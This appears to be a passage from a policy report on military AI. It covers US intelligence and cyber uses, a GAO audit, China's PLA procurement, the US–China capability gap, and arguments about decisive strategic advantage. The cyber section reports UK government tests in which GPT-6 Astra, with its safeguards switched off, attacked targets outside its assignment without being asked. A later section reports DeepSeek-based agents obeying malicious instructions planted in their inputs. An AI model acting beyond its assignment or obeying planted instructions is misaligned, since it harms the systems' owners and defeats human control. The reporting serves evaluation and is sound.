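Imagery analysis is the best documented use, and the NGA has used Maven's computer-vision models for it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, says that Maven can direct analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. The models label objects in the images, and analysts check the labels before judging what the activity means. For example, a model may correctly count forty trucks outside a depot, but analysts need other evidence to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack.

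Intercepted messages may pass through several models, each of which can introduce errors. One may turn speech into text, another may translate it, and a third may select which conversations a linguist should read. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that models often miss context and nuance, particularly in languages other than English. An agency could then treat an innocent person as a threat or overlook a real threat. Overlooked threats are harder to catch, because linguists check the messages the model selects but rarely see the ones it discards. To measure how often threats are missed, an agency would have to have people review a random sample of the discarded messages, which would take up some of the time the model saved.

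The agencies say little publicly about how well these tools work. In 2023 Randy Nixon, who led the CIA's branch for public sources, told Bloomberg that the agency was building a chatbot that would answer analysts' questions and show where the answers came from. Links to sources let an analyst check an answer quickly, but they don't help the analyst find what the model left out. The NSA has a strong reason to keep its methods secret, because an enemy who knew which phrases a translation model mistranslates could use them on purpose.

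Congress required the heads of the intelligence agencies, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy and safety. It also required testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Toh welcomes these requirements but considers them less substantial than the guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024. Words like "efficacy" need concrete measures, such as the share of hostile messages a translation system fails to flag.

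Drafting is easier to time, so officials quote more figures for it. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that GenAI.mil could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This was his goal for the tool, not the result of a trial. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built by a military team for the White House's World Cup task force has, in practice, cut the time to produce an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

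These savings are believable, but they shrink if someone has to check every sentence. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state invented facts with confidence. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which frontier models hallucinated on 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better. It also has models answer from memory, which is harder than summarising a document they have been given. Even so, an analyst who gets a draft in minutes may need hours to confirm it. Any mistake the analyst misses can spread, because other analysts may quote the report as if it were independent evidence.

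Combining data quickly also creates a security problem. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, in which an army gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single file contains the answer, but the model can infer it, and the answer is more sensitive than any of the files. An intelligence agency could in principle do the same with records a rival has left unprotected. The agency would get its answer faster and would also learn something no person had put together before.

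### Cyber operations

Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the agents work on securing, defending and attacking networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Their tasks include network analysis and data engineering, and human teams check all their work every day. Eubank plans to let them do more on their own as they prove reliable. He said that for now "humans are all responsible for risk", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

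The public results so far are again time savings. The head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force said in November that soldiers and programmers from the task force and the 101st Airborne Division had built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. In cyber defence, saving time can sometimes improve the result too, because an intruder found on the first day instead of the fourth has less time to steal files. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to shorten the delay further with agents that detect and respond to attacks on their own. More than 100 companies applied to take part.

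Frontier models come closest to a strategic capability, meaning one that could weaken a whole country and not just the unit under attack, in cyber operations. The code that a model writes can itself be the weapon, whereas a model used for targeting helps people who still need aircraft and missiles. The code needs no factory, an operator can run many copies of the model at once, and the target may be a power grid or an air-defence network. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists possible military uses that include operations at a speed and scale beyond human ability, and attacks on the other side's AI agents.

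Testers can also measure hacking more directly than most military skills, by letting a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model for this attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The percentages therefore reflect inclination as well as skill, and Astra might succeed more often if told to try.

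OpenAI reached a similar view of the model's power. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names it the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework's 2025 edition reserved this level for a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first applied the level below, "High", as a precaution in February, about seven months earlier. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and a high rating both advertises the model and obliges OpenAI to restrict it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so military operators would need separate access to use the model's full abilities.

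A model that can break into well-defended systems still might not decide a war. Armed forces keep some of their most important networks off the internet, and defenders can repair a flaw once they have seen it used. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems as the invasion of Ukraine began, which disrupted communications but didn't stop the Ukrainian army from fighting. AI might allow many such attacks at once. A commander who relied on them would need to know beforehand that they would work together and last long enough, and testing them on a simulated network gives only limited assurance of that.

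Rivals and criminals can use the same tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February. The attacker got into several devices with stolen passwords because the devices' owners had neglected basic protection. The report also finds that AI helps defenders search source code for flaws and watch large networks. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer may depend on how quickly organisations fix the flaws the models find.

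### Ten projects under audit

The military's use of AI is much broader than Maven and chatbots. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses, according to GAO's report on responsible AI, which appeared on 14 October. The auditors looked closely at ten projects. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, lists the main examples from what is almost certainly the same report:

| Organisation | Project |
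| --- | --- |
| Army | Sensors on the planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that detect and track enemy drones |
| Navy | Automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels |
| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, which lets air and sea drones from different makers work together |
| Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University | AI agents that combine data in one interface built on a language model |
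| Marine Corps | AI agents that help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters |
| Intelligence agencies | Automatic search for military objects in satellite images and video |
| Space Force | Software that tells disguised weapons in orbit from ordinary debris |

These examples can make frontier AI look more central to military power than it is. Many are narrow tools that depend little on frontier models, and most are still in development or testing. Only the Cyber Command project is described as using a language model, though the Marine Corps agents may well use one too.

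KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed an official from each of the ten projects about the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. This is partly good news, since a team that looks for risks is more likely to find them. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, the department may not notice when a target-recognition model starts to fail, for instance because the enemy has repainted its vehicles.

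Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the non-binding guidelines. But few people are available to help them, as the division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

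GAO was auditing guidance and oversight, so its survey doesn't show whether the ten systems work in combat. The first demonstrations of Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects, due by early July, should have provided better evidence, but in August Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department had missed that deadline and had not disclosed the projects' progress.

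## China's military AI and how well rivals can measure each other

Americans can read audits, court rulings and contract documents about their own military's AI, but they still can't tell how much it helps in battle. They know far less about AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese analysts have the same difficulty assessing the United States, so each side bases its plans partly on guesses about the other.

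### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as a sequence of three stages. Mechanisation gave the PLA tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatization" connects them with sensors and networks. "Intelligentization" means using AI and other new technologies to analyse the resulting data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is working on the last two together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

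The idea is part of a theory of victory that the PLA calls system destruction warfare. The PLA would try to paralyse an opponent by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts that coordinate its forces. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might not need to sink every American destroyer if it could cut the links that supply the destroyers with targeting data. AI is supposed to find such weak points by sifting through large amounts of data, and to guide strikes against them.

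Much of this resembles what the Pentagon wants from Maven. One difference is that PLA leaders distrust the judgement of their own officers, who have not fought a major war since 1979, and hope software will make up for it. Another is that China is trying to catch up. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which Chinese defence experts called AI a unique chance to match or surpass the United States militarily.

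### What the PLA has tried to buy

Most of the public evidence comes from contract notices that the PLA posts online. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many concern American strengths at sea and in space, including requests for software that recognises submarines in sonar recordings, follows ships by combining data from several sensors, or works out a satellite's orbit. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages that operators could use to make fake footage with swapped faces.

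The budgets for the PLA's requests are mostly small, and suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver. None of the requests is for a major weapon system. The PLA therefore seems to be running many cheap experiments with existing technology, since six months is too short to invent a new kind of AI. The CSET researchers could not find out which projects worked or whether any unit adopted the results. They also counted doubtful cases as AI, including some space "algorithms" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

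The PLA buys from a wide range of suppliers under a policy called military-civil fusion, which is meant to give it access to civilian technology. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still win the most.

Exercises are better evidence of adoption than requests. A US congressional commission reported in November 2026 that the PLA's exercises that year had included AI for recognising targets and dividing fire among them, according to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري* from SANA, Syria's state news agency. Chinese researchers quoted by the commission complain that they lack varied real-world data, which uncrewed systems need to recognise what their sensors detect. Some of this data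 could come from Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine.

### DeepSeek and other open models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, so an army can install it on a network with no internet connection without asking the developer for permission. The PLA can thus avoid a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, but it can't use the developer's newest unpublished work.

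Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's website carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the several million posted in that time, but they cover a wide range of tasks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for translation, flight-path analysis, control of groups of uncrewed vehicles, and a training ground for hackers where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack".

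By 2026 the PLA was seeking Chinese models besides DeepSeek. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees, which cites a request in May for four Chinese model families (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax) to run on an internal network. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They found that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the developer Zhipu several times, but did not establish what the visitors discussed.

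Chinese performance claims need as much scrutiny as American ones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison is also odd, because it gives human planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. The researchers reported the system's speed but not the quality of its plans.

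Some Chinese military experts are sceptical. The Jamestown Foundation reports complaints about uneven response times, small test samples and results that are hard to reproduce on a disrupted network. Experts found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, and warned that its V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The account describes V3 as the more compact of the two, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and they are the same size. Either the experts or the people summarising them made a basic mistake, so this evidence is rough.

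### Superintelligence or wide adoption

Americans who favour racing often assume that China is racing too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. If Chinese leaders have the same goal, American restraint could let China get there first. But the United States may be taking dangerous risks to win a race to AGI that China is not running if Chinese leaders mainly want to use AI throughout their factories, offices and army.

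*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The State Council's August 2025 target supports this conclusion because it concerns adoption, calling for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for them, which attracts users whose improvements attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let companies give their best work to the Americans if it believed the first superintelligence would decide everything.

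The evidence on the other side comes mostly from the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025. Chinese firms have also gone to great lengths to get advanced chips. But those chips are just as useful for serving millions of ordinary customers, and executives' ambitions don't show that the state has a programme to pursue the same goals.

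China's shortage of chips may also have forced it to focus on wide adoption. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China cannot yet make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs, which leaves it with weaker models and a dependence on computing power abroad. Chinese developers also give up less by publishing a model when the leader already has a better one. If the shortage eased, or if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was near, they could redirect the same laboratories and data centres fairly quickly. Public evidence suggests that China's present policy is to prioritise adoption, but it is a weak guide to what China would do after a breakthrough and could not rule out a small secret project.

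### Other military programmes

Other states are adopting military AI with much less computing power. Russia has put target-recognition software on attack drones in Ukraine, where it collects large amounts of combat data, which the PLA lacks. In Gaza, Israel used Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Probasco and colleagues compare both systems with Maven. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name from Lavender, while the army said that analysts verified each target independently. Britain announced a "digital targeting web" in 2025 to link its sensors and weapons, and it has unusual access to unreleased American models through its AI Security Institute. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and works with the French developer Mistral, partly to avoid depending on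 American companies. None of the four is close to leading in frontier models, but Russia and Israel have tested their tools in war, which China has not.

### What an intelligence agency can count

During the Cold War, satellite photographs eventually settled the American argument about a "missile gap". AI is much harder to photograph.

| Subject | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
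| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Sales, factory output, tenders | Smuggled stock, chips rented abroad |
| Data centres and power | Buildings, cooling equipment, grid connections | Which models the computers train or run |
| Research | Papers and patents | Unpublished algorithms, failed experiments |
| Models | Test results for released versions | Unreleased models, versions adapted for military use |
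| Military use | Procurement notices, parades, exercises | How well ordinary units use the tools |

Figures on China's AI chips are poor, even though chips look like the easiest part of its military AI to measure. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that a Reuters investigation found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, although Nvidia says US rules have shut it out of China's data-centre market (*Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which a count of the hardware inside China misses. SANA reports that the US Commerce Department announced rules on 16 November that require foreign data centres to identify their end users. The rules may slow Chinese developers and should give US analysts better figures.

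The PLA wants American chips, but the size of its demand is hard to measure. Taipei Times reports 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mention Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications don't show when the chips reached China, and some may have arrived before the 2022 US ban. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt existing models, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. These examples show that the PLA likes American hardware, but they don't suggest that it is building its own frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's most capable models come from its companies.

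Counts of procurement documents can mislead. An older CSET study identified 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The later total of 2,857 awards in two years implies a fourfold increase in the annual rate, but that increase may reflect the researchers' use of different samples and a broad definition of AI. A government can also restrict access to the documents. The 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and a later fall in public notices could mean either that the PLA had lost interest or that it had become more careful.

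Skill with AI is the hardest thing to observe. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA's September 2025 parade included ground robots, underwater drones and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Spectators could see the machines, but not whether their software could tell a tank from a decoy. Even the Pentagon, which has the login records for GenAI.mil, struggles to judge how well its own staff use it.

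Chinese analysts can learn much from American audits and press releases and can test American models through ordinary accounts, but they cannot test unreleased models or see how the NSA uses them. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and warn that two governments could look at the same technology and each conclude that it would win a war. Such private information is a standard explanation for why wars start.

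### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single capability score, then measures the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points, but the estimate covers only released models and skills for which tests exist.

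The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by roughly four to eight months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the estimate is only an indirect measure of China's position because some are not, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

The US government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests and found that the American models performed better, most clearly in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given, which would be a serious weakness in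 a military system. But the Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, so it has an interest in the result. Developers have also since replaced all the models in the comparison.

Other measures make the gap look almost closed. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. People may like two models' answers to everyday questions equally even if only one of the models can break into a well-defended network. A lag of several months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. If an ability doubles every four months, a rival seven months behind has less than a third of the leader's ability.

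A country can lose its lead in models before its troops get to use them. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil nearly seven months after OpenAI announced it, about as long as Epoch's average gap. If the PLA could install a new open model within weeks, its staff might sometimes have tools as good as American staff have, even though American laboratories are better. Nobody outside China seems to know how long the PLA takes.

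Officials who rely on public assessments may be even further behind. In its annual report on the PLA, published in December 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that China had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). By then the finding was about a year old, which is longer than the gap itself.

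### The surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown its first model of this type only four months earlier. CTech's *A profound threat* describes DeepSeek's model as comparable to those of leading American firms, at a fraction of the cost and computing power. Within a week, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

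Many Americans had underestimated how quickly a Chinese laboratory could reproduce a new method, and how much it could do with limited hardware. Some then overestimated DeepSeek by comparing American companies' total budgets with its figure of $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also had not overtaken the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote at the time that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls, but his estimate fits Epoch's later average.

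DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3 in December with a detailed technical paper, so specialists who followed the company had good reason to expect something like R1. The release came as a surprise more because few investors and officials had paid attention than because China had concealed it.

It is still unclear how DeepSeek made its progress. The House committee on China reported in April 2025 that the company had "highly likely" copied American models unlawfully and appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted chips, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. American executives, whose companies compete with DeepSeek, told the committee that its staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts for US models, CyberScoop reports. The explanation matters for forecasts of the gap between American and Chinese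 AI. If DeepSeek was simply efficient, chip controls will delay China less than their supporters hoped. If it had a hidden stock of chips, stricter enforcement might restore some of the American lead. If it depended on copying, its progress should slow whenever it loses access to American models. All three may be partly true, which makes future advances hard to predict.

### Distillation and theft

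Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, saves the answers and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. The developer needs an account with the teacher's owner but doesn't need the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

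Distillation can be very cheap. Elbaum mentions a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable student model for $600. The team started from Llama, which Meta had already trained at much greater expense, and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions. Most of the student's knowledge came from Llama, so the low price does not mean that anyone can build a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap, while Luong also credits Chinese laboratories with technical advances of their own.

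Chinese military researchers also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, some of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. In one case, a PLA cyber unit wanted help with sensitive source code but could not use a foreign model on a classified network. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside the military network. Other researchers shrank an image model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets after losing contact with its operator. The article does not say that the original image model was American, so not every case in the review can be counted as copying from the United States.

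The American teachers named in the review, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were far from the frontier by 2026. Experts told Reuters that a student picks up only some of its teacher's abilities and cannot reproduce its general intelligence, according to a Ukrainian summary, Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*. This partial transfer makes the gap harder to estimate, because a student may do well on tests that resemble the teacher's answers but fail on an unfamiliar problem. Its score can therefore overstate how well it would perform in a war. Analysts also rarely know how much a developer has copied. The Trump administration says that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, and the Chinese government rejects such accusations in general.

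Theft could end a lead much faster. A frontier model's weights are computer files, and a spy who copied them would have the whole model, including any abilities the developer had never released. The thief would still need chips to run it and engineers to improve it. Stolen designs and methods are less immediately useful but can save years of work. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files on AI chips and data centres from 2022 onwards, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Google learned of his Chinese business ties only in late 2023, months after most of the copying. During such a delay, the victim's government would overestimate a lead that the thief's government knew had shrunk.

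Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff in AI laboratories and receive important new models before the public does. This would give the armed forces a head start and keep Chinese developers from using the models to train their own during the delay. Chinese analysts would also lose their best means of measuring American AI, and would have to judge it from leaks and from officials' talk of "decisive military superiority".

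## How a lead in AI is supposed to become military dominance

American laboratories seem to be several months ahead of Chinese ones. In most technologies a lead of that size would have little military value, because an air force that gets a better radar half a year before its rival has an edge for half a year. People who expect dominance from AI think it is different because AI can help to build better AI. Their argument has four steps:

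1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, which speeds it up.
2. As research accelerates, a lead of a few months becomes a very large lead in ability.
3. The leader applies its AI to military technology and gets weapons far ahead of everyone else's.
4. Those weapons decide conflicts, or rivals give in because they expect to lose.

The conclusion is less likely than any one of the steps. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. That would not rule out racing, because a government that saw a one-in-four chance of a rival dominating it would have good reason to make a large effort to prevent it.

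### The case at full strength

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says he meant technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its opponents but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well. A state with subnuclear dominance might win any battle at sea but still not dare to threaten a nuclear rival's survival. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition.

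Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the result with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition or more, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the death toll at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq.

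Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as those decades were. If AI research accelerated fast enough, even a few months might be enough, because the leader could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down. He also wants a long lead for safety, since a country only two months ahead would have no time to pause and check its systems.

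The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) acted on a similar hope in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to allow multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, though they were voting on the whole document. They defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The addition comes closer to superintelligence, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build. The recommendation also doesn't explain how AGI would become military power.

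The Trump administration has adopted the goal of dominance, though not necessarily in Bostrom's sense. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Lawfare quotes, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI but defines the prize as setting standards and gaining economic and military benefits. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that for years, talk of an AI race could mean either a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition. The difference matters because a country that loses an economic competition can try again.

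Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game, in which two countries each decide whether to race, to show how much depends on how much the winner gains. The numbers only rank the outcomes for the first country. The last column reflects the authors' doubts about a decisive advantage and their view that a mutual race is dangerous.

| First country | Second country | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
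| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, the first country does better by racing whatever the second does. With the revised numbers, it gains nothing by racing if the second holds back, and the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But if the second country races, the first still does better by racing too (1 against 0), so racing is never the worse choice in this table. The paper's case for restraint therefore depends on persuading or deterring the other country, or on the dangers of a mutual race being worse than a rival's victory, which it considers possible.

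### From a few months to a large lead

AI already writes most of the code at some laboratories. Rendall and colleagues see this as arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is weak evidence, because the experts were guessing about something that has never happened, but it shows that the idea has support well beyond Aschenbrenner.

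A made-up example shows how acceleration would widen a lead. Suppose the first major improvement takes the leader 12 months, and each improvement halves the time needed for the next, to 6 months, then 3, then one and a half. A rival follows the same path six months later. After 12 months the leader has made one improvement and the rival none. After 22 and a half months the leader has made four and the rival one. The gap in ability has tripled, from one improvement to three, although the rival has stayed six months behind throughout.

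Now suppose that each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last. The faster research and the harder problems cancel out, every improvement takes 12 months, and the leader is never more than one improvement ahead. The first two steps of the argument therefore depend on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention evidence of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which would make it easier to catch up than to stay ahead. They accept that AI might avoid this limit by finding better algorithms. Nobody has measured the speedup and the growing difficulty well enough to know which is larger.

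Even a runaway loop might not put the leader far enough ahead of a close rival to dominate it. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that would defeat anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it more plausible that the leader would need to be many levels ahead, for example at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) similarly argues that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. A very advanced AI might easily defeat the armed forces of 2026, but by then the rival's forces would have advanced too.

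Theft could also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that observers generally put the AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security. Only a company at level five could resist a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner worries that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. If he is right, a laboratory that speeds up before it secures its models may also advance its rival's research.

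### From research to weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, which would make it more valuable than any single weapon. AI could shorten design work, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them in real weather and against real sensors, fix what fails and set up factories. Faster design would not speed up these steps much. Better simulations would replace some tests, but engineers can trust a simulation of a new material or engine only after comparing it with physical measurements.

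Production may be the tightest limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. The Commission's own analogy to the Manhattan Project supports this, because the project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants that made uranium and plutonium and only a small share on the laboratory that designed the bomb.

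Aschenbrenner answers that AI will solve robotics, and that robots will then build factories to produce more robots, millions of interceptors and billions of drones. This is the most important reply to the sceptics, because a robot workforce would ease nearly all the physical limits at once. It could run a test range day and night, and a country that no longer needed skilled workers could expand production much faster than any past war economy.

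Aschenbrenner suggests economic growth of tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in just over two and a half years and grows nearly fourteenfold in ten. That could produce overwhelming material superiority within a decade but not within months, so his claim that a few months could be decisive depends on hacking and other weapons that need few factories.

The leader in models might also not be the leader in robots. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, says that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is pioneering "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. A country that starts with a quarter of its rival's robot output and doubles it every year would catch up in two years if the rival's output stayed the same, but never if the rival's output also doubled every year. To close the gap, an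 American lead in AI would have to make American factories grow faster than Chinese ones, even though Chinese factories could use AI that is only months older.

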